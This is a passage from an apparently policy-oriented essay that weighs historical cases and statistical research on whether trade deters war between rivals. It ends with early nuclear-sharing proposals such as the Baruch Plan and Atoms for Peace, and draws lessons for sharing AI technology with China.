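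The other reviewers doubt that Japan was only defending itself. Richard Maass points out that its leaders had wanted for half a century to dominate Manchuria and would not promise to leave the Soviet Union alone. He finds it hard to separate their fear of decline from a wish to expand. Fordham thinks Copeland neglects Japanese politics. Assassinations, such as the murder of the prime minister by naval officers in 1932, helped leave uncompromising men in charge. Many of them thought Japan would probably lose the war, and other leaders might have chosen differently.

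Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, find the case puzzling for another reason. Japan was weak but rising, and models like Fearon's predict that a rising state will keep the peace while its power grows. They fault such models for ignoring how a country's growth depends on the international economy. Japan was running out of oil, so it could not expect to be stronger if it waited.

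The attack also counts against the view that one side's lead keeps the peace, since the American economy was about five times the size of Japan's. Shea notes that the American embargo did make Japan drop its immediate plans against the Soviet Union and return to negotiations. But Washington was asking Japan to give up the empire it had been fighting for since 1931, and Japan's leaders preferred to risk losing a war.

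### Western Europe after 1945

France and Germany had fought three wars in 70 years. On 9 May 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting both countries' coal and steel industries under a joint authority that other countries could join. He said this would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951, and it began work the following year.

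The founders of the European Coal and Steel Community chose coal and steel because armies needed them for weapons. Members gave up tariffs and quotas on the coal and steel they traded with each other. Companies had to publish their prices and report large investments to the new High Authority, which could fine them and, in a crisis, limit their production. A member would therefore have found it difficult to build up an arms industry in secret. The Community could give warning and make breaking away harder, but it did not make war materially impossible, because the mines and steelworks stayed where they were and a determined government could have taken control of them.

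The plan also dealt with a commitment problem. In 1950 the Western allies still limited West German steel production. Jean Monnet, the French official behind the proposal, warned that West Germany wanted to raise its output to 14 million tonnes a year and that the Americans would insist on allowing it. France could not limit German industry for much longer, and a German promise never to use the extra steel for weapons would not have been credible. Under the plan, Germany could rebuild its industry but would share control of it with France. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer welcomed the idea because France would accept the same rules.

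Trade then grew quickly. The six countries sent about 30% of their exports to each other in 1958, when they started a wider common market, and about half by 1970. Ito (2025) writes in *Trade and War, Revisited* that war between France and Germany has been unimaginable since Schuman's initiative.

But much else had changed too. The United States had joined NATO in 1949, a year before Schuman spoke, and it kept a large army in West Germany. West Germany had no army until 1955, and then placed its forces under NATO command. France could risk letting German industry recover because American troops were there to protect France from both the Germans and the Soviets. This supports the view that a dominant power keeps the peace, at least among its own allies.

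Both countries were now democracies, which may also help explain the peace, but they had been democracies in 1923 too, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to collect coal that Germany owed as reparations. Nuclear weapons may have mattered mostly by deterring the Soviet Union, since France did not test one until 1960 and West Germany never had any.

An earlier experiment casts doubt on the idea that pooling an industry is enough to prevent war. In 1926 steelmakers in Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg formed a cartel that divided production between them. It collapsed in the Depression, but they revived it in 1933, and it was still operating when the Second World War began. Unlike the later Community, the cartel was a deal between companies that gave no public body power over national industries and had no American military backing.

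An American alliance isn't always enough to secure peace either. Greece and Turkey were both in NATO when they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. The peace between France and Germany also didn't depend entirely on a common enemy, because it continued after the Soviet Union collapsed and most American troops went home. American protection probably made the Community possible, and the Community then gave Germany a way to recover without frightening France. It is hard to say how well either would have worked without the other.

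### East Asia after 1979

In 1993 the political scientist Aaron Friedberg argued that Asia was "ripe for rivalry" and more likely than Europe to see conflict after the Cold War. China was rising fast, several countries claimed the same islands, and memories of past wars were bitter. He also noted that Asian countries had few economic ties with each other.

Christensen (2023), in *Mutually Assured Disruption*, points out that East Asia has had no war between states since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. He attributes much of this to the cross-border production networks that developed after Friedberg wrote, especially once China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. By 2022, trade between the United States and China was worth more than $700 billion a year.

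Christensen builds on the work of Helen Milner, who studied trade disputes in the 1970s and 1980s. She found that companies that imported parts and sold abroad had less reason to ask for tariffs, because tariffs would make the parts more expensive and the companies could lose sales if other countries retaliated. Christensen thinks production networks likewise give countries a reason not to fight. He uses them to help explain why China and Japan have not fought over the Senkaku islands, which China calls the Diaoyu. When Japan's government bought three of the islands from a private owner in 2012, crowds attacked Japanese shops in China and Chinese ships began regular patrols. Neither country opened fire, and they traded more than $300 billion in goods that year.

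His best evidence concerns Taiwan. Beijing has been hostile to the island's government since 2016, and Taiwan depends on trade with the mainland far more than the mainland depends on Taiwan. Yet Chinese sanctions have mostly hit goods such as fruit and soft drinks. About 70% of what Taiwan sells to the mainland is electronics and telecoms equipment, which Chinese factories need. This suggests that production networks affect which sanctions Beijing chooses. It is harder to show that they have prevented an invasion.

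Christensen also argues that fear of sanctions kept China from selling large numbers of weapons to Russia after 2022, although Xi Jinping did not want Putin to lose. But in 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that China was supplying about 70% of Russia's imported machine tools and 90% of its microelectronics, which helped Russia make its own weapons.

The peace has not been complete. Chinese and Vietnamese troops kept fighting along their border in the 1980s, and in 1988 China drove Vietnamese forces from a disputed reef. Christensen notes that both the 1979 invasion and the 1988 clash came before the region's economies were closely connected. But the calmer period began several years before the deepest integration, so trade cannot have started it. In 2025 Thailand and Cambodia, members of the same regional trade bloc, fought along their border. The fighting killed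 dozens of people, well short of the 1,000 battle deaths that scholars usually require to call a conflict a war.

Realists can explain the same peace by American military power. The United States has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. When China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Christensen agrees that military deterrence matters and has become harder to maintain as China's forces improve. The two Koreas trade very little and have not fought a full-scale war since 1953, which suggests that deterrence can keep an armed peace without trade. That peace has still been violent. In 2010 North Korea shelled a South Korean island, and investigators concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk a South Korean warship the same year.

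A single decision may also have produced both the trade and the peace. From 1978 Deng Xiaoping made economic growth China's priority, which meant opening the country to foreign business and avoiding expensive conflicts. If China kept the peace for the sake of growth, the trade was partly a result of the same choice. Trade could still have strengthened that choice later by giving more Chinese companies and officials something to lose in a conflict.

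Copeland emphasises that China could expect its trade to keep growing for most of this period. Christensen worries about how American policy affects these expectations. He borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between coercion, which threatens a punishment that the other side can avoid, and brute force, which weakens the other side whatever it does. A threat to impose sanctions if China attacks Taiwan is coercion. The 2022 chip controls were brute force, because no change in Chinese behaviour would have lifted them. Christensen accepts some controls of this kind. But if they spread to much of the economy, Beijing would expect to lose its trade whether or not it attacked, and the threat of sanctions would no longer deter it.

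### Russia and Europe to 2022

In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports and more than a quarter of its crude oil. Germany bought more than half its gas from Russia. Russia depended on Europe too, since about three-quarters of its gas exports and half of its crude oil went there. Oil and gas provided about 45% of the Russian government's budget.

German governments had encouraged this trade since the 1970s, partly because they hoped it would improve relations with Moscow. They continued to do so after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The following year, European companies agreed with Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, to build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipelines under the Baltic Sea to Germany. Chancellor Olaf Scholz suspended the project on 22 February 2022, two days before the invasion. That April the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had supported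 the pipeline as foreign minister, said that continuing to support it had been a mistake.

Russia's large energy trade with Europe was not enough to stop it from invading Ukraine. Defenders of the commercial peace can answer that Russia did not attack its main customers. Its trade with Ukraine had already collapsed, with Russia's share of Ukraine's exports falling from about a quarter in 2013 to about 5% in 2021. Like Austria-Hungary and Serbia after the Pig War, the two countries had little direct trade left to protect.

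That answer does not work for 2014, when Russia took Crimea from a country with which it still traded heavily. Trade was part of the dispute, because Ukraine had been about to sign an agreement tying its economy more closely to the European Union, while Moscow wanted it in a Russian-led customs union. Copeland's theory fits this case better than a theory based only on the amount of trade, because Russia could expect its economic position in Ukraine to get worse. But Putin's arguments were mostly about NATO, history and the Russian-speaking population.

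In *What World War I can tell us about international commerce and war*, Gartzke and Lupu discussed the 2014 Ukraine crisis. They thought lessons from 1914 could be useful for understanding it only if economics and war are still related as they were then.

Europe's dependence on Russian gas may even have made Moscow bolder, as one would expect from Morrow's argument. Europe could not quickly replace gas that arrived through fixed pipelines, so Putin had reason to expect a weak response. In the last three months of 2021, Gazprom sent Europe about a quarter less gas than a year earlier, although prices were very high, and it let its storage sites in Germany run low. Russia may have wanted to make its customers as vulnerable as possible, but it may also have been pressing Germany to approve Nord Stream 2. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows how much energy mattered in the decision to invade.

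The pipelines under the Baltic and Black Seas also reduced what Russia risked by attacking Ukraine. Most Russian gas for Europe had once crossed Ukraine, so a war there could have cut off Russia's sales. Even after the invasion, Russia kept sending gas through Ukraine, and paying it for transit, until their contract ran out at the end of 2024. The usual argument is that trade deters war because fighting would end the trade, but here both sides found it worth continuing.

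European governments sent weapons to Ukraine, and Western countries froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, so Moscow was wrong if it had expected Europe not to intervene. Russia stopped most of its pipeline gas deliveries to Europe during 2022, but Europe found other suppliers at great expense. High prices still raised the Russian government's income from oil and gas that year, so the immediate cost to Moscow was smaller than one would expect from the trade figures alone.

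On 21 February, before the invasion, Putin said publicly that the West would impose sanctions whatever Russia did. This may have been an excuse, but if he believed it, the threat of sanctions gave him little reason to hold back. The sanctions the West imposed after 2014 would have made this easier to believe.

Ito puts more weight on the kind of government. An elected leader who ignores companies and consumers can lose office, while an authoritarian one has much less to fear from them. This would explain why Russian businesses with much to lose did not prevent the war. It does not explain why China, also authoritarian, has fought no war since 1979.

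### Patterns across the five cases

The fighting often began over a third country or region. Germany and Russia went to war after a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and the United States and Japan were in dispute over China and Indochina. Russia attacked Ukraine, while Russia's largest energy customers were further west. Trade between two rivals may do little to protect a smaller country between them, and a great-power war can start there. Taiwan is in a similar position today, although both China and the United States need what it makes.

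Leaders were also willing to sacrifice trade they expected to lose anyway. Grey thought Britain's trade would stop whether or not it fought, and Japan had already lost its oil. Putin said sanctions would come regardless. In Western Europe after 1945 and in East Asia for most of the period after 1979, governments could expect trade to grow as long as they stayed at peace.

These patterns fit Copeland's theory fairly well but do not prove it. Both peaceful regions also had American protection, and governments that want peace tend to trade more. Historians have records of what Tojo told the emperor, but not yet of what Putin or Xi tells close advisers. The cases are also famous because of how they turned out, so they leave out quiet relationships, a criticism Fordham made of Copeland's cases.

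Even without these problems, five cases would be too few to show whether trade makes war less likely. Suppose two rivals have a 2% chance of going to war in any year, and trade halves it to 1%, which would be a very large benefit. Over the 43 years from the end of the Franco-Prussian War in 1871 to 1914, the chance of at least one war would be 1 − 0.98<sup>43</sup>, or 58%, without trade and 1 − 0.99<sup>43</sup>, or 35%, with it. A war in 1914 would therefore not have been surprising even if trade had halved the risk every year. A long peace would also be weak evidence that trade had helped, because the rivals would have had a 42% chance of staying at peace for all 43 years without it.

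## What statistical studies find about trade and war

Researchers can get far more than five cases by treating every pair of countries in every year as a separate observation. For each observation, they record how much the two countries traded and whether the pair had a militarised dispute. They then test whether pairs that traded more had fewer disputes than otherwise similar pairs.

In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) counted 536,381 such observations between 1950 and 2000. Only 2,390 of them, or 0.45%, involved a display of force, a use of force or a war. Wars made up 19% of those 2,390, and most of the rest were uses of force short of war, such as a blockade or a limited attack.

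### Why a simple comparison misleads

Wars disrupt trade, so countries that have fought each other will trade less whether or not trade prevents war. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig 2024), a survey of the research, cites an estimate that trade between enemies fell by 85% in the wars of 1870–1997. Martin and colleagues found a smaller drop, of more than a third, because they left out the world wars and included minor disputes. Even so, trade took about 17 years to return to normal.

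Some trade continues even in a total war. Mariya Grinberg (2021), in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, notes that at the start of the First World War, Britain restricted only a fifth of the exports it would eventually keep from its enemies, and that it traded with them until October 1918. If leaders expect some trade to continue during a war, trade gives them less reason to avoid one than its total value suggests.

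Friendship between countries can also make trade look more effective at preventing war than it is. The United States and Canada trade heavily and do not fight, but they would probably be at peace even if they traded much less.

Distance and size can hide a real benefit of trade. *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence?* (Hegre 2009) starts from the gravity model, in which trade grows with the size of both economies and shrinks with the distance between them. Large countries and close neighbours also have more disputes. Suppose that heavy trade halves the yearly risk of a dispute for every pair of countries, from 2% to 1% for neighbours and from 0.1% to 0.05% for distant countries. If 80 of 100 heavily trading pairs are neighbours, the average risk for the 100 pairs is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.05% = 0.81%. If only 20 of 100 lightly trading pairs are neighbours, the average is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.1%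 = 0.48%. The heavily trading pairs have the higher average risk, so a researcher who ignored distance would conclude that trade causes disputes.

### The argument over cause and effect

Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, tried to establish whether trade or peace came first. Using data on nearly 10,000 pairs of countries between 1885 and 1992, they tested whether a pair's trade over the previous seven years helped to predict a fatal dispute (one that killed at least one soldier), after accounting for the pair's fatal disputes over the same seven years.

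They found that trade did reduce the risk of conflict. For two neighbours with no recent disputes, raising trade from the 10th percentile among neighbouring countries to the 90th lowered the yearly risk of a fatal dispute from 0.86% to 0.58%, a reduction of 32%. With a simpler method, they had earlier estimated that trade reduced the risk of all disputes by 43%.

The same calculation gives some support to the view that a lead keeps the peace. The risk of a fatal dispute was 71% lower when one country was more than 50 times as strong as the other than when it was 1.3 times as strong, measured by population, industry and armed forces. But nothing the United States does with AI chips will give it an advantage that large over China.

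Looking at past trade does not entirely separate cause from effect, because merchants who expect a war may stop trading years before it starts. Low trade would then come before the war without having caused it. Martin and colleagues found that trade fell in the three years before a dispute when they measured each country's imports relative to its imports from the United States, but the fall was not clear when they used imports from Switzerland instead.

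Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data from an earlier period, 1870–1938. Her 14,341 observations included 270 disputes and 14 wars. Close trade ties made disputes more likely but had little effect on wars.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured dependence. Barbieri used each partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used trade with each partner relative to the size of the country's economy. A country that trades very little, but does half of that trade with one neighbour, is highly dependent on that neighbour by Barbieri's measure and hardly dependent by theirs. Oneal and Russett's measure is closer to what a country would lose in a war. Martin and colleagues also object that Barbieri did not control for distance. She did control for shared borders, but that only partly accounts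 for distance.

In *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny used data for 1950–92 and two linked equations, one for how disputes affect trade and one for how trade affects disputes. When they estimated both effects together, they found that disputes reduced trade, but trade no longer had a clear effect on disputes. Hyung Min Kim and David Rousseau got a similar result a year later.

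This method works only if each equation includes the right causes. *Trade Does Promote Peace* (Hegre, Oneal and Russett, 2010) points out that countries' size and the distance between them affect both trade and disputes, so they belong in both equations. One of the two studies had left distance out of its dispute equation, and the other had not fully allowed for size. When Hegre and colleagues corrected these problems using the same data, they found that trade again reduced disputes.

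They also argued that the earlier results made little sense, because if war damages trade, leaders who ignored the damage would be acting irrationally. But Morrow showed that trade can embolden rational leaders as well as restrain them, so logic alone cannot settle whether trade prevents war. Most of the evidence suggests that trade makes conflict less likely, though this result has more than once appeared or disappeared when researchers changed a single control variable.

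### Investment and economic development

Trade's apparent effect may also be due to other factors. *Investing in the Peace* points out that global capital markets are far larger than trade in goods and services. Gartzke developed this argument in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), using data for 1950–92. Pairs of countries had fewer disputes if both let money move freely across their borders, if they were economically developed, and if their foreign policy interests were similar. Once he included these factors, trade added little to the explanation.

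Like Angell, Gartzke thinks an invader cannot easily seize the wealth of a modern economy, so rich neighbours have less reason to fight over land. But rich countries can afford to send forces far from home, so development does not reduce their disputes with distant countries in the same way.

His results offer limited reassurance about the United States and China, because he judged each pair of countries by the one with the more restricted capital market, and China still tightly controls money going in and out. His method also does not establish whether capital restrictions come before the fear of conflict or result from it, since a government may restrict foreign investment because it already fears conflict.

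### When trading partners are easy to replace

*Economic interdependence and the likelihood of war* (Hover, Buchenrieder and Sokolsky, 2025) reviewed research published between 1977 and 2022. It concluded that scholars had neglected moderator variables, the conditions that strengthen, weaken or reverse an effect. If trade restrains some countries and emboldens others, studies that estimate a single average effect will keep producing conflicting results.

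Martin and colleagues examined one such condition, how easily a country can replace its trading partner. In their model, which builds on Fearon's account of private information, talks fail less often when the two countries together have more to lose, so trade between them makes war less likely.

Trade with countries other than the potential enemy has the opposite effect. Suppose a war would deprive a country of imports worth 10 from its enemy and destroy 20 of its own production. It would lose 30 if it traded with nobody else. Substitutes worth 12 from other countries would reduce that loss to 18, giving it less reason to compromise.

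The effect of wider trade depends on other countries continuing to trade with a country while it is at war. Martin and colleagues found that disputes since 1950 reduced imports from third countries by about 5% at most. The effect also depends on the goods having substitutes. If the goods are parts that a factory needs together, such as optics for a lithography machine, Martin and colleagues say the effect could reverse.

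To test the model, they compared disputes with trade four years earlier and let the effect of trade vary with distance. They then calculated how likely disputes would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, the results were:

| Trade between the two countries | Their trade with everyone else | Average chance of a dispute in a year |
|---|---|---|
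| Level of 2000 | Level of 2000 | 4.46% |
| Level of 1970 | Level of 2000 | 4.81% |
| Level of 2000 | Level of 1970 | 3.41% |
| Level of 1970 | Level of 1970 | 3.67% |

More trade between neighbours made disputes between them less likely, but more trade with other countries raised the risk by a larger amount. As a result, globalisation since 1970 had raised the risk of a dispute between neighbours from 3.67% to 4.46%, an increase of 21%. It made hardly any difference for countries more than 2,000 km apart.

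The evidence is stronger for the harmful effect of openness than for the effect of trade between two countries. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, the effect of openness remained, but trade between the two no longer had a clear effect. They attribute this to unreliable trade figures for countries in conflict. They also studied trade changes that came from European tariff preferences for poor countries and from growth elsewhere in the world, and again found that openness and trade between the two countries had opposite effects.

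Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun disagree about openness. Their 2016 study, quoted in *The Evidence on Trade and Peace*, analysed 243,225 observations from the same half-century. They found that both kinds of trade promote peace, and that openness to the world does so most for countries that are far apart. The two studies' findings differ most for neighbours. Neither suggests that trading with the rest of the world makes war much more likely between distant rivals such as the United States and China.

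Openness may also give outsiders a reason to stop a war, a motive that Martin and colleagues' model leaves out. Gallea and Rohner (2021), in *Globalization mitigates the risk of conflict caused by strategic territory*, divided the world into squares about 55 km across and recorded violence in each from 1989 to 2018. Places near straits and capes had more fighting than other places when world trade was low, but not when it was booming. Gallea and Rohner suggest that major powers step in to keep important shipping routes open. Most of the violence they counted was within countries, so their findings provide little evidence about a war over the Taiwan Strait, where the major powers would themselves be fighting.

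Martin and colleagues' model gives more reason for hope about the largest wars. If the whole world were divided into two hostile blocs, more trade between them could only make war less likely, because neither would have anyone else to trade with. But this result comes from the theory, not the data. It also requires that no important country stays neutral, and many might keep trading with both sides in a war between the United States and China.

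### A test using air routes

*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the growth of air transport to identify changes in trade that had nothing to do with politics. It covers pairs of countries around the world from 1962 to 2014.

Better aircraft helped trade between some pairs of countries much more than others. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, which shares an author with the study, compares two pairs. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq has to travel 14,000 km, through the Suez Canal and around Arabia, while the direct air route is less than 3,000 km. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft changed little for them.

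As long-range jets and cargo planes made flying cheaper, trade grew most between countries linked by roundabout sea routes. Feng and colleagues tested whether disputes between those countries also became less likely. How roundabout a sea route is depends on the shape of the coastline, so an existing friendship or a recent war cannot easily explain the result.

One study estimates that doubling the trade between two countries reduces the probability of a militarised dispute between them by about 30%. It also finds that with more trade, disputes are less intense and governments are less likely to see each other as threatening rivals. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia, and China was among the countries whose risk fell most.

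The 30% reduction applies to a risk that is usually small. According to Thoenig's figures, the average pair of countries has had a dispute in 0.142% of years since 1816. A 30% cut would lower that to about 0.1%, which means roughly four fewer disputes a year for every 10,000 pairs. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, the same cut would lower the yearly risk from about 1.9% to 1.3%.

Doubling trade is also a very large change. If the effect is the same at every level of trade, a 5% increase would lower the risk by only about 2.5%. Selling chips to a rival would therefore make little difference unless it added a great deal to total trade, or unless chips restrain governments more than other goods of the same value. On the same assumption, halving trade would raise the risk by about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43), so broad decoupling would be much more dangerous than a ban on a few products.

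For a second test, Feng and colleagues used the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. The economist Bengt Söderlund calculates that the opening cut an average of 3.9 hours from the affected routes and increased trade as much as a 9.1% tariff cut would have. Most of the increase came within three years. CSIS reports that the result for conflict was the same as in the first test.

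Söderlund's work also suggests that personal contact might explain some of the peace. Trade rose even in goods that do not normally travel by air, so cheaper air freight cannot be the main reason for the increase. Shorter flights made it easier for people to meet, and meetings between officials, investors and students might reduce hostility too, in which case trade would not account for all of the 30%. The second test is also harder to interpret because of its timing, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and East–West tensions soon began to ease.

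Feng and colleagues checked a wide range of other explanations, and their result held. Their study provides stronger evidence than the older comparisons did that trade itself reduces disputes. It is less certain how well the estimate fits the United States and China. Ships can cross the Pacific from China to California almost directly, so in this respect the two countries are more like Germany and Norway than Lithuania and Iraq.

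### From small disputes to great-power war

Great-power wars are too rare for anyone to estimate directly how trade affects them. Thoenig counts fewer than 150 wars between states since 1815, and few of those had great powers on both sides. No great powers fought each other in a war between 1962 and 2014, the years that Feng and colleagues studied. The nearest case was the 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union, which by most estimates killed far fewer than the 1,000 soldiers needed to count as a war. As the earlier calculation for two rivals showed, a long peace is weak evidence that trade helped.

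The data on smaller wars are also thinner than they seem. Researchers count every pair of enemies separately, so the Gulf War of 1991 appears as many wars between Iraq and the members of the coalition. And countries at war often lack reliable figures on trade. Martin and colleagues had to drop many observations from their main analysis for lack of data, and they lost wars far more often than lesser disputes:

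| Type of dispute | All observations, 1950–2000 | Observations in the main analysis | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of force | 455 | 280 | 62% |
| Use of force | 1,482 | 809 | 55% |
| War | 453 | 134 | 30% |

Oneal and Russett similarly left out all but the first year of each world war. Statistical studies therefore cover the largest wars worst.

A fall in disputes would mean fewer great-power wars only if trade prevented some of the disputes that could lead to war. Suppose that out of 100 disputes, 90 are minor and ten are dangerous, and one of the dangerous ones leads to war. If trade prevents 30 minor disputes, the total falls by 30% but the risk of war does not change. If it prevents 27 minor disputes and three dangerous ones, both the total and the risk of war fall by 30%.

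Some evidence suggests that trade prevents serious disputes too. Oneal and Russett found that trade reduced fatal disputes somewhat more than disputes in general. Martin and colleagues estimated that trade between two countries had a larger effect on wars than on all disputes, but the estimate for wars was much less precise.

Other results suggest that trade does little once a quarrel has begun. Thoenig describes a study by Vincent Vicard, covering 1950–91, which separated the start of a dispute from its escalation into war. Trade between the countries in a dispute had no significant effect on escalation. Belonging to the same customs union or common market cut the chance of escalation by about two-thirds, but ordinary free trade agreements did not. Vicard thinks this is because closer unions bring leaders together regularly and help them judge each other's intentions. If so, the European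 Coal and Steel Community may have done more for peace as an institution than through the trade it created. However, the crisis study mentioned earlier links complex supply chains to crises that did not escalate.

A great-power war would also do so much other damage that the prospect of losing trade might hardly affect the decision to fight. In the Second World War, lost trade still added more than a third to the direct cost. Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor, whose estimates Thoenig cites, put the direct cost to the countries that fought at an average of 6.6% of GDP in perpetuity, and lost trade at another 2.5%. In a nuclear war, lost trade would add almost nothing to the destruction. Trade could still matter earlier in a crisis, when leaders are deciding whether to blockade an island or send ships and neither side expects nuclear weapons to be used.

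Distance is another reason for caution. Martin and colleagues found that trade had almost no effect on disputes between distant countries, which seldom have disputes anyway. Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 km apart, but American forces are stationed in Japan and South Korea, and the two countries' most likely dispute is over Taiwan, which is much closer to China. The distance between the capitals therefore understates the risk of a dispute.

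Because wars are rare, some economists study military spending instead. Thoenig reports that Michelle Garfinkel and colleagues examined 67 countries between 1986 and 1999 and found that trade with rivals was associated with lower military spending, while trade with friends was associated with higher spending. This fits Martin and colleagues' argument about replaceable partners, and it is one of the few results that deals with rivals. The years around the end of the Cold War were unusual, though, because many rivals were becoming friendlier and cutting their armies anyway.

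Thoenig calculated the risk of war from a model instead of estimating it from past wars. The model combines trade figures with assumptions about how much damage a war would do and how badly leaders misjudge each other. In the model, the chance of settling a dispute between the United States and China peacefully has been 100% since 2001. But the chance for Russia and Ukraine was also 100% until 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, and still 94% in 2018. Thoenig warns that the figures are only illustrative. The model deliberately leaves out leaders' political aims, such as national prestige, which seem to have mattered a great deal in Ukraine.

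Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, used a more detailed version to ask how far the United States should cut its trade with China. If it bought less from China, it would have less to lose in a war and could make fewer concessions in a dispute. But it would also have less reason to hold back, so talks would be more likely to fail.

In Mayer and colleagues' model, the best American tariff on Chinese goods would be 13% if there were no risk of war. If leaders settle nearly all disputes peacefully, the best tariff falls to 8%, because the extra trade helps keep disputes peaceful. But if the chance of a peaceful settlement is below 60%, the best tariff is above 13%, because war is likely enough that the United States should prepare to manage without Chinese goods. Mayer and colleagues suggest that governments get the probability of a peaceful settlement from their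 diplomats and intelligence agencies, since they cannot estimate it from trade data.

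## What happened when rivals shared earlier strategic technologies

Most of the trade in these studies was in ordinary goods, which buyers use up or wear out. But a country that has learned to make something can keep making it after trade stops. A few governments have offered a strategic technology to a rival, or let their companies sell one, and those cases are closer to AI diffusion than ordinary trade is.

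### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had nine. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had already warned that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. His speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium, run every plant that made dangerous amounts of bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use research reactors under licence. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs,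 dispose of the ones it had and hand over its know-how.

Baruch saw that sharing the peaceful technology would bring other countries closer to a bomb. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build one, but a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted violators punished swiftly, with no veto for any of the five great powers.

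Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls.

The dispute over which step came first was a commitment problem. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. If the United States then abandoned the plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its own project for nothing. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The United States was also withdrawing troops from Europe and feared the Soviet army there, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy.

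The United States did little to make its offer easier to believe. On 1 July it exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific. A month later President Truman signed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

At the end of the year, 10 of the Commission's 12 members voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly.

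A better offer might have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given the bomb up. Some Americans called for a preventive war to stop the Soviet Union from getting one before it tested its first in August 1949. That bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki, because Soviet spies had obtained the design. The American monopoly lasted about as long as Bush and Conant had predicted, and the United States got nothing in return for losing it.

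### Atoms for Peace

The next American offer required much less, as no country would have to give up the bomb first. In *Atoms for Peace* (1953), President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other material to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity.

Eisenhower wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear war, but he also expected the plan to favour his side. Two days after the speech, he wrote in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Molotov objected that reactors for electricity also produce material for bombs, so the plan would spread the means to make them. The Soviet Union nevertheless joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when it opened in 1957.

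The agency never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, and the superpowers did not shrink their arsenals to fill it. The American stockpile grew from 1,169 weapons in 1953 to 31,255 in 1967. Suppliers mostly gave nuclear aid directly to countries they chose. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers used them largely to strengthen relations with friendly countries. Concern about the spread of weapons explained very little. Washington and Moscow competed for the friendship of third countries, much as Washington and Beijing now compete to supply AI.

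Some recipients used nuclear aid for weapons. Canada helped India build a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise.

The Soviet Union went much further with China, which was then its ally. In 1957 it promised China a sample atomic bomb. Relations worsened, and in 1959 it refused to deliver the bomb, but by then Soviet engineers had helped China design a uranium enrichment plant. China used uranium from that plant in its first bomb, in 1964, and five years later the two countries were fighting on their border. Iran also changed sides, after revolutionaries overthrew the Shah in 1979, and it kept the research reactor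 that the United States had given it in the 1960s. Know-how can outlast an alliance, so a government that shares it risks strengthening a country that may be hostile 20 years later.

### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

These cases could be exceptions, since only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used his data on agreements to show that civilian aid made countries more likely to seek the bomb, particularly if they faced a military threat, and more likely to succeed. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk. He concluded that any nuclear aid can be put to military use.

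Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear aid makes a weapons programme cheaper and quicker, so governments are more tempted to start one when a threat appears. Another possible explanation is that governments that already want a bomb ask for civilian aid as a cover. Both could be true, and they are difficult to separate because governments leave few records of when they made secret plans.

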